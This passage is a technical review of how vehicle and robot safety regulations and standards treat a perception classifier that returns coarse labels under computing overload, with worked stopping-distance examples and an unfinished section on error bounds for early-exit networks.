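The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two closely matched texts. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on approving vehicles and recognising other countries' approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

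Regulation No. 185 can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. Under a legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month.

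GTR 26 does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country begins its own process to adopt all or part of the text after a vote establishes it. A country that decides it can't adopt the text gives its reasons in writing. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulations.

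#### Detecting and responding to road users

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, analyses the draft. The draft requires that an automated driving system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. The system's driving must not cause a collision, and if one is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. Going by this analysis, manufacturers have no minimum specificity to meet for a label and no fixed deadline for producing one.

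Classes do appear in an annex that lists road users' behaviour. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes a dispute over them in May 2026. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Other experts noted that the annex already described animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision to a later meeting.

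The annex lists what road users do, and a classifier need not use the same categories. But the planner must still handle everything a coarse label covers, so the requirement to respond to relevant objects applies to both the label and how the planner uses it.

#### Failures and fallback

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 amendment on how manufacturers describe a system's response to failures. The description includes fallback operation, redundancy, the use of different kinds of system for the same task, and the removal of automated functions. If a manufacturer classed an overloaded computer as a failure, it could describe an early exit that returns a coarse label as a form of fallback operation.

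When an automated vehicle can't continue, it has to reach a mitigated risk condition, a stable state that reduces the risk of a crash. The United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions about this condition in September 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper's reasons for entering the condition include collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the system's intended operating conditions and failed handovers to a person. A coarse label is not one of these reasons, although a lasting loss of classification could amount to a fault.

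A proposed guidance text, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, says the driving performance rules specify when the vehicle must reach the condition, but not how. According to the text, the vehicle is expected to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway first, or drive to the nearest parking space. Earlier, in April 2026, experts recommended leaving out an explanation of this part of the rules because they had not fully explored how different kinds of automated system would carry out the fallback.

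These stops take much longer than a few camera frames. An amendment to an annex of GTR 26 pairs fallback to a mitigated risk condition with a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A car braking at that rate from 50 km/h needs 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. It would slow by only about 6 km/h in 400 milliseconds.

#### Evidence instead of pass marks

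Manufacturers must justify their design in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also run an audited safety management system and monitor vehicles after sale. Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum that the texts rely more on these measures than on strict pass-fail tests.

For perception, this means the manufacturer proposes the evidence. Draft guidance encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios, and how many, they chose for testing the fallback response. The European Commission's revision of that passage removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. The draft guidance also limits when a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk. A proposal from the standards body SAE would base that judgment on how often a degradation occurs and how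 severe its effects are within the declared operating conditions.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers and suppliers in the United States, supported GTR 26 but objected to parts of it. The text requires a system to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", which the Alliance considers impossible to measure at present. The Alliance also objects that manufacturers must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without guidance on how many scenarios are enough. A manufacturer testing how its system copes with an overloaded computer at crowded crossings would not know how many crossings the authority expects it to test.

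Exact limits would have drawbacks too. A rule that required a leaf label within 100 milliseconds would penalise a car that treats every pedestrian as a possible child, although such a car may be safer than one that acts on a quick but wrong "adult". But without a limit, authorities in different countries may accept very different evidence for the same classifier. A UK paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, also identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific provisions for assessing them.

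### A parking rule that needs no fine classes

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at low speed. It requires the car to keep a safe distance from all road users and objects. It bases that distance on the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies the object, the distance and a maximum speed of up to 30 km/h.

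The safe distance already assumes the smallest vulnerable road user, so a car that can't tell a child from an adult doesn't need to change it. The regulation also distinguishes moving objects from movable ones that are standing still, without requiring the system to identify what either is. It therefore puts into law the idea that one response should suit every class under a label.

The definition ties the smallest relevant object to what the system can detect, so on a literal reading a manufacturer with poor sensors could specify a larger object. The approval authority could reject such a choice, because it sets the pass and fail criteria and can request additional tests. The tests include placing the smallest relevant object behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space.

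The same regulation allows a car to continue its trip if it seems to leave its permitted area because of a temporary positioning error and the system then confirms that it is still inside. The car does not have to enter what the regulation still calls a minimal risk condition. The provision covers only positioning, but it is a useful precedent for a brief loss of detail in a label, which is a similar case.

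### The fallback terms of SAE J3016

SAE J3016 defines the levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. It places no duties on manufacturers, although many laws and standards use its terms. Its definition of monitoring the road includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects, as well as preparing a response, but does not specify how detailed the classification should be.

In J3016, fallback is the response when the system fails in a way that affects its driving or leaves the conditions it was designed for. A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over, but a Level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition itself. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) cites the definition of this condition as one that reduces crash risk when a trip "cannot or should not be completed".

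Other bodies have defined a minimal risk condition differently. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, gives two definitions. The January definition was a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision, and in June this became a "stable, stopped condition". Under the June definition, a car that slows to 30 km/h and keeps driving has degraded gracefully but has not reached a minimal risk condition.

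The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) found that "minimal risk condition" is also ambiguous because J3016 defines it by what is attainable given the limits of the vehicle, the surroundings and the automated system, while people often use it for what they can reasonably expect regardless of that system's limits. Suppose a car's computer is so overloaded that the car can only stop in its lane, although there is a clear shoulder beside it. Stopping in the lane would meet J3016's definition, even though people would expect the car to reach the shoulder. If regulators used only that definition, a manufacturer could lower the standard by installing a weaker computer.

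ISO 23793-1:2024 covers the manoeuvre that takes a vehicle to this condition. iTeh Standards' *ISO 23793-1:2024* (2024) describes the standard's rules for choosing between types of stop and its test procedures for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. The standard excludes the detection methods that trigger a manoeuvre, so it doesn't specify whether a coarse label should trigger one.

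### Faults, insufficiencies and AI components

The main international standards for vehicle safety engineering are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells the full texts, and its free previews generally contain the scope and definitions but not the detailed requirements.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers rate each vehicle-level hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it, and then derive requirements for the components. The standard doesn't require any particular level of detail in an object's class. A classifier needs a given level only if the vehicle's safety requirements depend on it.

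Two of its ideas matter for coarse labels. Degradation means a move to reduced functionality, performance or both, and a degradation concept sets out when the system makes that move and what it can still do afterwards. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism steps in. The system has to detect and react to the fault within that interval.

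Suppose a fault delays braking for a child who steps out 1.5 seconds ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it must start at least 1.16 seconds before it would reach the child to stop in time. That leaves 0.34 seconds for the system to detect the fault and react. If a monitor detects a missed deadline after 100 milliseconds and the planner switches to its most cautious response within another 100 milliseconds, the car has 140 milliseconds to spare.

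ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification is incomplete or the system's technical abilities are too limited. The standard calls either shortcoming a functional insufficiency. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance, such as low sun blinding a camera, that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour or prevents the system from dealing with foreseeable misuse. Manufacturers look for such conditions, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a criterion they have justified in advance. This standard fits perception errors better than ISO 26262 because a neural network can mislabel a child while every part of the computer works correctly.

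ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends this work to components that use artificial intelligence. Its public scope covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in these components. It describes their safety-related properties and architectural measures, such as monitors or redundant components, that limit the effect of a poor output. An early exit that returns a coarse label could be one of these measures, but it is unclear from the public scope whether it qualifies or what evidence it would need.

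ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at the whole-vehicle level. Its public scope contains no rule for choosing between a leaf label, a coarse label and abstention. It is a technical specification rather than a full international standard, so its contents may still change.

### UL 4600 and objects outside the taxonomy

UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for an autonomous product. A manufacturer can choose its own technology, but must support its claims with evidence and have them independently assessed. Its perception clauses deal with the system's set of classes, which the standard calls an ontology, and with objects that fit none of them. Of all these texts, UL 4600 comes closest to addressing how a taxonomy should handle coarse and unknown classes.

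A manufacturer that uses a coarse label would have to show that it is a defined class with a known meaning for the planner. If the taxonomy contains only leaf classes such as "adult" and "child", the planner may be unable to use an unexpected "vulnerable road user" label. The safety case should also cover objects such as a person in a large costume, for whom even "vulnerable road user" may receive a low probability. The Tempe crash showed that a class for unknown objects is not enough without a safe response to it.

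### An overload that lasts 400 milliseconds

Suppose the car approaches the child at the kerb at 50 km/h, processing ten frames a second. Its computer becomes overloaded, so for four frames the network stops at an early exit and returns "vulnerable road user" before returning "child" again. The car travels 5.6 metres during those four frames. The coarse label is true, and the object's position and velocity stay accurate throughout.

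Whether this counts as a fault, an insufficiency or normal operation depends on the text, the cause of the overload and the planner's response:

| Text | Status of the 400 milliseconds | Evidence the manufacturer would need |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR 26 | normal operation if the car still responds properly to the child; a failure situation if it can't | a safety case, a description of the failure response, and monitoring after sale |
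| ISO 26262 | a fault if something malfunctioned; otherwise outside its scope | the cause of the overload and a reaction within the fault-tolerant time interval |
| ISO 21448 | an insufficiency if a limit of the design contributes to a hazard | the scenes that cause overload, their frequency and the remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | open: an insufficient output or a planned safety measure | probably the early exit's error rates and tests of any monitor |
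| ISO/TS 5083 | open: the public scope has no rule for labels | probably validation of the whole vehicle under heavy load |
| UL 4600 | normal operation if the safety case covers the coarse class and the overload | an argument linking the class to a safe response, with test results |
| SAE J3016 | normal operation, because the system is still detecting and responding | none, because the document only defines terms |

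#### The cause decides between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

The same label can have very different causes, and the cause determines which standard applies. If a blocked fan has made the processor overheat and slow down, the hardware has a fault and ISO 26262 applies. ISO 26262 also applies if an error in another program has kept the processor busy for too long, because it covers software faults and the ways one program can disturb another's timing. If thirty pedestrians have appeared at a crossing and everything works as designed, ISO 21448 applies, with the crowd as the triggering condition.

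An engineer who sees only the label can't tell these causes apart. The vehicle would also have to record the processor's temperature and clock speed, the running time of each program, the number of detected objects and the exit the network used. Without those records, a manufacturer might add computing power when a new fan would have fixed the problem.

Whether the blocked fan also counts as a perception failure depends on the perception system's specification. If the designers specified a coarse label for times of heavy load, the fan has a fault but the perception system is operating normally. If the specification required a leaf label in every frame, the perception system has failed too. In either case, the fan needs repair, and the manufacturer has to show that the car is safe until then.

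Under ISO 21448, an incomplete specification is itself a functional insufficiency if it contributes to a hazard. This limits a manufacturer's ability to make every coarse label count as normal operation by writing a specification that accepts any true class. If the specification accepts "vulnerable road user", the planner must respond safely to that label.

#### The planner decides whether there is a hazard

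If the planner's response to "vulnerable road user" is safe for every class under it, the four coarse labels create no hazard, and the 400 milliseconds count as normal operation under ISO 21448. The car may slow slightly more than necessary.

Suppose instead that the planner waits for a leaf label before braking. If the child steps out just as the overload begins, the effect depends on the distance:

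| Time until the car would reach the child | Result of braking 400 milliseconds late |
|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | stops about 6 metres before the child |
| 1.5 seconds | hits the child at about 11 km/h |
| 1.2 seconds | hits the child at about 28 km/h |

These figures assume braking at 6 metres per second squared, with no delay while braking force builds up. With immediate braking, the car would have stopped in time in all three cases. The overload is now hazardous, even though the label is true, because the planner has no response to that label. Depending on the cause, this is a safety-relevant fault under ISO 26262 or a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

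The remedy in this example is to change the planner, but the manufacturer could still need evidence about the classifier. A planner that handles "vulnerable road user" safely won't help if the early exit sometimes labels a child "motor vehicle". The evidence should therefore include the early exit's error rate, ideally with a statistical bound, measured on frames from drives in which perception was overloaded.

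#### Frequency matters under the UN rules

Overloads that look minor individually add up across a fleet. If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and have one overload an hour, the fleet has 10,000 overloads a day. If a child is about to step into the road within braking range during one in every 1,000 overloads, the fleet has ten dangerous encounters a day. Under SAE's proposed guidance on unreasonable risk, this frequency would count alongside the severity of the outcomes. Ten such encounters a day would be acceptable if the cars braked normally, but not if they waited for a leaf label before braking.

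The assumption of one in 1,000 is also likely too low if crowds cause the overloads, because children are more common near crowded crossings than on empty roads. A manufacturer would need to measure how often overloads occur when children are nearby, rather than multiply the two average rates.

Reaching a mitigated risk condition would be the wrong response to a single overload of this length, because the computer would recover long before the car stopped. A car that stopped in its lane every hour could also cause rear-end collisions, and the UN rules require automated vehicles to avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic. The case for slowing down or stopping would be much stronger if the overload lasted several seconds or returned at every crossing. The texts don't give a threshold in seconds, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it in the safety case.

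Monitoring after sale may not be enough to reveal the problem. GTR 26 requires a data recorder, and an amendment requires camera images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. Those images could show the child, but not which exit the network used. An overload without a crash or another recorded event might leave no trace unless the manufacturer logs it separately. GlobalAutoRegs notes a reporting category for vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition when they need to, but the car in this example never needed to reach one.

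Some automated systems would have no label to log because one AI model performs the entire driving task. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN drafting group examine these end-to-end systems, warning that investigators may have difficulty finding the cause when one crashes. An overloaded computer could also slow an end-to-end system, but the manufacturer would have to show the effect of the overload directly in the car's steering and braking.

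## What robot and machinery standards require when perception falls short

Most factory robots can stop almost anywhere without creating a new danger, whereas a car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind. Robot standards can therefore rely on a simpler safeguard than a classifier. A sensor detects when anything enters a zone around the machine, and the machine then slows or stops, whatever the object is.

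### Stopping without a class

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A horizontally mounted laser scanner watches an inner protective field and a larger warning field around a robot arm. Outside the warning field, a person has no effect on the robot. Between the outer boundary *d*₁ and the inner boundary *d*₀, the robot's speed falls in a straight line with the person's distance *d*:

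*v* = *v*nom × (*d* − *d*₀)/(*d*₁ − *d*₀),

where *v*nom is the normal speed. With boundaries at 2 and 4 metres, the arm runs at half speed when someone is 3 metres away and stops when they reach 2 metres. Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring.

The stop at the inner boundary is a protective stop. A sensor triggers it automatically, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. According to a table of safety functions from the consultancy IBF Solutions, a protective stop under the 2025 robot standard is intended to end all hazardous functions that the protective device is meant to control. That definition does not depend on the object's class.

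The standards grade the reliability of safety functions, including the protective stop, by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. At level d, the default for a protective stop, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. The level also depends on redundancy, how many of its own dangerous faults the system can detect, and how well it resists a single cause that disables several parts at once.

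A classifier's good test score can't stand in for a performance level, because an error rate isn't a rate of dangerous failures. At ten frames a second, a network that mislabels one frame in 10,000 makes 3.6 errors an hour. That is millions of times the rate of dangerous failures allowed at level d, but the network isn't millions of times less safe, because one wrong frame rarely injures anyone and errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together.

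*Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016), a paper on field robots, argued that performance levels apply to how the safety function operates, not directly to how well a perception algorithm performs. On that reading, a sensor could have flawless electronics and still fail to recognise a person in fog. Later sensor standards address this gap.

### How delay lengthens the required distance

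A robot must begin to stop early enough that it is at rest before a person reaches it. In speed and separation monitoring, the required distance *S* is

*S* = *v*h(*T*r + *T*s) + *v*r*T*r + *v*r²/(2*a*) + *M*.

The first term is how far a person walks at speed *v*h while the robot reacts (*T*r) and brakes (*T*s). The second is how far the robot moves at speed *v*r before it starts braking, and the third is its braking distance at deceleration *a*. *M* is a margin for how far a hand can reach into the sensing field before being detected and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

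*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example with a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so braking takes 0.5 seconds. With a margin of 0.33 metres, the distance is 1.12 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 1.90 metres. Changing one or two inputs gives:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
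|---|---|
| none | 1.90 m |
| perception takes 0.1 seconds longer | 2.16 m |
| perception takes 0.4 seconds longer | 2.94 m |
| robot moves at 0.25 metres per second | 0.92 m |
| robot moves at 0.25 metres per second and perception takes 0.4 seconds longer | 1.66 m |
| robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared | 2.95 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving. If the robot has slowed to 0.25 metres per second, it can take about half a second longer and still stay within the original 1.90 metres. That speed is the maximum the 2025 robot standard allows for its "reduced speed" function.

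During use, a heavier payload, a worn brake, a hot motor or a dirty sensor can increase the distance a robot must keep from a person. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* gives the example of a robot 2.0 metres from a person, which is 0.86 metres too close under the conditions at the time.

The choice of inputs matters just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 metres per second, an arm moving at 0.3 and a reaction time of 0.08 seconds. These values give a distance of roughly 0.35 metres, but at the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres per second it would be about 0.53. The system's perception ran at only 10 hertz. If waiting for the next image added 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, the distance would grow by 0.11 metres at the assumed speeds.

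A controller also has to account for changes in distance after braking starts. According to *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the gap may become much smaller before the robot comes to rest, so the paper's controller predicts the smallest gap over the whole braking manoeuvre.

### The current editions

| Standard | Edition | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
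| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | 2025 | industrial robots, and the cells built around them |
| ISO 13849-1 | 2023 | performance levels for safety-related control systems |
| ISO 3691-4 | 2023 | driverless industrial trucks |
| ISO 13482 | 2014, with a replacement in the approval phase in June 2026 | personal care robots; the replacement covers service robots more widely |
| IEC 61496-1 | 2020 | light curtains, laser scanners and similar protective devices |
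| IEC TS 62998-1 | 2019, with a replacement planned for 2027 | any sensor used to protect people |

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new editions of ISO 10218. The 2011 edition required level d for every robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition keeps that requirement for most robots but allows level b for small ones with a moving mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 newtons and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because safety depends on the whole task, including the tool the robot holds.

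ISO 3691-4 requires a driverless truck to detect people in its path, and its tests use cylinders that stand in for a leg or a body lying on the floor. A truck can pass if its sensor detects something of human size, even if its software can't tell a person from a bucket and the truck stops for both.

Service robots move among members of the public, where checking only whether something is in a zone is less practical. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that stopped for every chair leg would not finish cleaning. The 2024 draft of the new ISO 13482, *Robotics*, has separate clauses on sensing objects, sensing the travel surface, and autonomous decisions. It also treats stability as a separate safety function, which matters for robots that can fall over.

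### What the sensor standards count as a failure

IEC 61496, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), suits the fixed task of detecting parts of an adult's body indoors by their shape and how much light they reflect. It grades devices as type 2, 3 or 4. IEC TS 62998-1, or IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), is broader and covers sensors that classify people and distinguish them from other objects. Its performance classes run from A to F, and class D corresponds to performance level d, according to the trade magazine Controls Drives Automation's *Certifiable sensor safety outdoors*. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* announced the first outdoor scanner certified to IEC TS 62998-1, which has to keep working in fog, rain and snow.

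The 2026 draft of its replacement, IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026) (Slovenian for "safety of machinery"), contains two definitions that apply directly to a classifier short of time:

- A loss of detection capability occurs when the sensor fails to detect an object within the limits of use that the manufacturer specified.
- A failure to danger leaves the sensor unable to perform its safety function "within the stated response time".

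Under the second definition, a failure that delays a correct answer is as dangerous as one that prevents any answer. If a sensor has a stated response time of 100 milliseconds and a fault makes it take 400 to report "adult", it has failed to danger. If the safety function only requires detecting that a person is present, and the sensor reports "person" after 80 milliseconds, it has performed its function. A coarse label could therefore be the only output specified for a safety sensor, provided the manufacturer can show that it arrives on time and is reliable enough.

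The draft counts classification as a possible step of detection. An annex covers the body sizes of children, and the draft notes that sensors in public places may also need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. Narrow classes are a practical risk because a sensor trained to find upright adults may miss a child or classify a person in a wheelchair as furniture.

Both the 2019 edition and the draft also provide for confidence information, which a sensor sends with its measurement or decision. An informative annex to the draft separates faults, which trigger a reaction such as a stop, from errors that the sensor can report through lower confidence. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the part on algorithms, extends this to software built from training data. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020) works through examples, including a mail-carrying robot with two separate safety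 zones.

However, confidence is a poor guide to danger. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a robot's detector gave people an average confidence of 0.87 at a distance of 0.91 metres, and cabinets only 0.61 at about the same distance. A rule that widened the safety margin as confidence fell would have left the smallest margin around people. Confidence explained 9% of the variation in the system's risk score, and distance to the nearest obstacle explained 37%. The score may have been built partly from distance, which would raise the 37%, but the detector's higher confidence for people than for cabinets doesn't depend on the score. It is therefore sensible for a robot to add caution when confidence is low, but not to come closer because confidence is high.

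### Machine learning inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is a technical report on artificial intelligence in functional safety, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It classifies uses of AI by how much they influence a safety function. In the uses with the most influence, the AI can make the safety system's decision itself. In the middle category, the AI plays no part in the safety function but may influence it indirectly. In the last, engineers have separated the AI so thoroughly that it can't affect the safety function.

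The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs extra methods, which engineers can identify, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A large neural network would fall into the second class at best. Standards committees have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

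In the European Union, Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. An independent body will have to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, as well as such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A network that keeps learning after sale clearly qualifies, but it is arguable whether one with fixed weights does. A manufacturer that wants a classifier to decide whether a robot stops would be wise to plan for the independent assessment.

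For self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy, the regulation also requires that records of safety-related decisions be kept for a year. As with cars, these records would be more useful if they included the exit that produced each label.

### Slowing for "person or animal"

Suppose a driverless truck travels at 1.5 metres per second and slows to 0.5 for the last 4 metres before it passes anything in its warning field. Each slowdown adds about 5 seconds. If 80 of the 100 objects it passes each hour are pallets, slowing only for "person or animal" would save seven minutes an hour. The same response suits everything under this label, and a small network could probably produce the label early.

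The saving is safe only if the protective field doesn't depend on the label. Suppose the network mistakes a crouching worker for a pallet and the truck doesn't slow down. The truck still stops in time if the field is long enough for full speed, but not if engineers have shortened it on the assumption that the truck always slows for people. In the worked example, the field for 0.25 metres per second would be 0.98 metres too short for a robot moving at 1 metre per second. A system may switch to the shorter field only once a safety-rated measurement confirms that the robot has slowed.

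The draft of IEC 62998-1 distinguishes a safety-related zone, the part of the sensor's view used to protect people, from an automation-related zone, which is used for the machine's ordinary work. A coarse label that makes a truck slow early for comfort or throughput belongs in the automation-related zone. Under TR 5469, this use would count as separate from the safety function or, at most, as an indirect influence on it.

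A label can also add a reason to stop. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a safety system for orchard machines in which separate channels detect people, high-visibility vests and any object inside a given volume. If one channel detects a person within 4 metres and another detects no vest, someone may be breaking the site's clothing rule, and the machine can stop. A camera could also detect a person leaning over a scanner's flat measuring plane, or a cat below it. If the extra channel fails, the machine is no less safe than it was with the zone sensor alone, as long as nobody relaxed the other safeguards because the channel was added.

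Replacing the zone sensor with the label is much harder to justify. Like class-free detection in a car, the sensor still works when a classifier would mistake a worker carrying a large box for a box, but it also stops the truck more often for harmless objects such as buckets. These needless stops create a safety risk because they tempt people to switch the sensor off, but the truck can avoid many of them by steering around a pallet before the pallet enters the protective field.

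### Robots that cannot safely stop

A walking robot falls when its power is cut, so the assumption so far that a stopped machine is harmless doesn't hold for it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot that moved small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace. A light curtain on the open side sent a stop command by radio, and the robot had to come to a balanced standstill under its own control.

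In a conventional machine, two monitored switches cut the power. In the Siemens example used for comparison, they have about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The humanoid has no such switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for its balancing software. Its stop can't yet be certified, although there are established methods for assessing detection.

The stop also takes a long time:

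| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| safety controller reads the signal and decides | 19–50 ms |
| radio message | 30–39 ms measured, up to 192 ms permitted |
| robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time at about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person walks 1.76 metres, more than the length of the workspace's shorter side. The 1.1 seconds seems to include the measured radio delay. With the longest permitted radio delay instead, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, and the person walks another 25 centimetres.

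Stopping harder doesn't solve this, because too abrupt a halt can itself cause a fall. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in mid-step usually has to put its foot down first. In 12 trials with the radio link cut, the robot reached a stable standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but 12 successes are too few to rule out a fall in as many as one stop in five.

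An early coarse label would help this robot more than it would help a truck. If a camera reports "person" while someone is still 4 metres away, the robot can finish its step, shorten its stride and be standing on both feet before the light curtain trips. The robot's onboard lidar already triggers an additional stop for obstacles, and the researchers deliberately left that stop out of the certified safety argument. A coarse label could likewise be an extra measure outside that argument.

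Drones are a harder case, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover them because ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes airborne robots. If a multirotor drone loses power at 30 metres, it hits the ground after about 2.5 seconds at up to 24 metres per second, and if it was flying forward at 10 metres per second, it lands some 25 metres further on. Hovering is the nearest equivalent to a protective stop, but it needs working motors, a position estimate and battery charge, so it only postpones the decision about where to land. The label "person or animal" is specific enough for that decision, because the drone should avoid landing on either. Abstention is less useful for a drone than for a truck, because a drone can avoid unidentified ground only while it has charge to spare, and it will come down when the battery runs out, whether or not it has identified what is below.

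ISO 10218-1 now requires a robot arm to hold its position safely if the power fails, because an arm that goes limp drops its load. On a mobile robot, braking can tip the load over. A crate 0.4 metres deep, with its centre of mass 1 metre above the deck, starts to tip at a deceleration of about 2 metres per second squared, the braking rate in the worked example. If the robot brakes half as hard to keep the crate upright, the required distance rises from 1.90 to 2.95 metres, so its protective field has to grow by more than a metre as soon as it picks up the crate. An early "person" label lets the robot slow down gently before anyone reaches the field, although it can't shorten the required distance.

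## How error bounds are set for each compute budget

An early "person" label helps a planner only if an engineer knows how often it will be wrong. With a single classifier, the engineer can bound the error rate using one threshold computed from a calibration set. A network with early exits produces new scores at each exit, and the compute budget determines which scores the vehicle can use. The engineer therefore has to decide which kind of error to bound, and whether the bound applies to one exit or to the answer the network returns, whichever exit it comes from.

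### What a bound can promise

Published methods bound at least three different things:

- hierarchical error, where the label is neither the true leaf nor a class containing it
- disagreement, where the early answer differs from the one the full network would have given
- a missed truth, where a prediction set leaves out the true class

Suppose a network stops early on 1,000 objects and returns a leaf each time. An engineer then runs all the layers on the same objects and compares the labels:

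| Early label | Full network's label | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 835 |
| wrong | right | 75 |
| right | wrong | 45 |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 15 |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 30 |

The early labels are wrong for 120 objects (12%) and the full network's labels for 90 (9%), so stopping early lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. The two labels disagree on 150 objects (15%). This network would meet a 5% limit on lost accuracy but exceed a 5% limit on either errors or disagreement.

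An engineer can measure disagreement between the early and full networks' answers on unlabelled recordings, which saves the cost of labelling. But this measure doesn't count mistakes that both answers share, such as calling a child "adult" twice. It gives only an upper limit on the early error, equal to the full network's error plus the disagreement, or 24% here. Coarse labels also need a special rule, because a plain comparison counts an early "pedestrian" and a full-network "child" as a disagreement even though both labels may be true.

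A single class from the taxonomy makes a hierarchical error exactly when it excludes the true label. This equivalence doesn't hold for a set such as {child, truck}, which can include the true label even though the root is the only class that contains both members.

*Fair Risk Control* (2024) aims for a stronger guarantee, in which the rate holds separately for each answer. Under an ordinary 90% guarantee, "pedestrian" could be right 98% of the time and "motor vehicle" only 80%. The stronger guarantee would require 90% for each.

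### One threshold for the whole network

*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) bounds the accuracy lost by stopping a network early. The network stops at the first exit where the highest class probability reaches a threshold λ, the same for all exits. If no exit reaches it, the last layer gives the answer. A lower λ saves more computation and usually causes more errors.

They call the quantity to bound the performance gap risk:

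*R*(λ) = E[loss(early answer, truth) − loss(full answer, truth)].

If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, *R* is the 3 percentage points in the example above. If the full network's answer replaces the true label, *R* becomes the rate of disagreement with the full network, called consistency risk.

To set the threshold, a program tries a grid of values for λ on *n* calibration examples. It keeps the lowest λ for which

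(*n* × measured gap + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε,

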